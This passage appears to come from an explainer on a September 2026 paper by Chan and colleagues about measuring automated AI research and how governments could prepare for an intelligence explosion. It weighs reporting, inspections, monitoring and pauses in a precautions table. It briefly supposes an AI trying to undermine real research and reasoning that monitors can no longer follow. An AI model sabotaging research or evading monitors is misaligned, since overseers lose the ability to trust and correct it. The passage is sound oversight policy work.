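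None of the 14 compares the cost of automated research with the cost of the same work done by people, which is what the disagreement is about. Companies could add this comparison fairly easily. For a sample of finished projects, they would record the cost of all inference and experiments (including failed attempts), the hours people spent directing and checking the work, and the time from start to finish. The elapsed time would give the speed, and an estimate of what each project would have cost with human staff would give the cost ratio.

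Most of the other measurements concern oversight. Companies would count defects in AI-written work, grouped by how carefully people had reviewed it, and record every case in which an AI tried to undermine real research. Staff surveys could show whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as other teams.

Chan and colleagues think companies already track much of this information, such as how they use their compute, but would be reluctant to publish it. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. A company that fears regulation might also report less automation than it has, so outside checks would be necessary.

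Timing is the harder problem, because many of the measurements show automation only after it has happened. If a single human task is holding up research, the measurements could show almost complete automation for a year while the pace of research barely changes. Automating that last task might then speed up research enormously but hardly change the measurements. The fast picture predicts this pattern, so a government that waits for a large change in the measurements could miss the speedup.

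### What policymakers could do now

In their September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues want governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies, to be able to steer or restrain an explosion, and to help society adapt to one. Progress would be too fast for normal policymaking once an explosion began, so they want the preparations finished beforehand and activated as evidence comes in.

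Governments could require companies to file standard reports on what limits their research progress, how much of the research AI does, and who decides whether to use a new system more widely. The reports would help researchers estimate r, the returns to research effort, which requires data on how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Independent evaluators could also test systems before companies use them internally.

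Besides the pauses and pace limits already described, governments could make further development conditional on safety measures such as close monitoring of automated research. They could also support safety research through tax incentives, prizes or grants of computing power. Grants would be most useful in the slow picture, where a company with few copies of the AI researcher has a strong incentive to use them on capabilities. In the fast picture AI labour is plentiful, so the money would do more good paying for people and tools to check the results.

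Countries could lower the risk of conflict by sharing information about incidents, running war games and making clear whether they would try to stop another country from scaling up automated research. Understandings like these take years to negotiate, so they would help in the fast picture only if talks were already well advanced.

For adaptation, Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans, safe ways to use AI in government, legal limits on that use, and better defences against misuse, such as medical countermeasures. AI can design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to manufacture and distribute it. A slow first system would leave more time for this work, and all of it would still be useful if the system turned out to be fast.

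The table ranks the main precautions by how much each depends on the speed of the first system. Chan and colleagues don't rank their proposals this way.

| Precaution | Holds up in | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reports on internal research, with the cost ratio added | Both | They show which picture is coming true |
| Inspectors already inside the companies | Both | A fast system leaves no time to send them in later |
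| Secure weights and isolated networks | Both, but more urgent if fast | High running costs don't stop a wealthy state |
| Triggers based on research ability and pace | Both | They don't depend on the system being expensive |
| Repeated tests of whether people and monitors can still follow the reasoning | Both | Cost cuts may make a readable system unreadable |
| Verification tools for a joint pause | Both, but more valuable if fast | Three months would double the time for checking |
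| People reading every research report | Slow only | A fast workforce writes far too many |
| Triggers based on price | Slow only | A fast system is cheap from the start |
| Inspections that count the chips running AI researchers | Slow only | A fast workforce of the same size needs a hundredth of the chips |
| Grants of computing power for safety research | Mostly slow | Scarce copies would otherwise go to capabilities |
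| Training large numbers of reviewers before the system exists | Mostly fast | In a slow period, training can start later |
| Limits on training compute alone | Neither | Inference gets around them, and better software outruns them |
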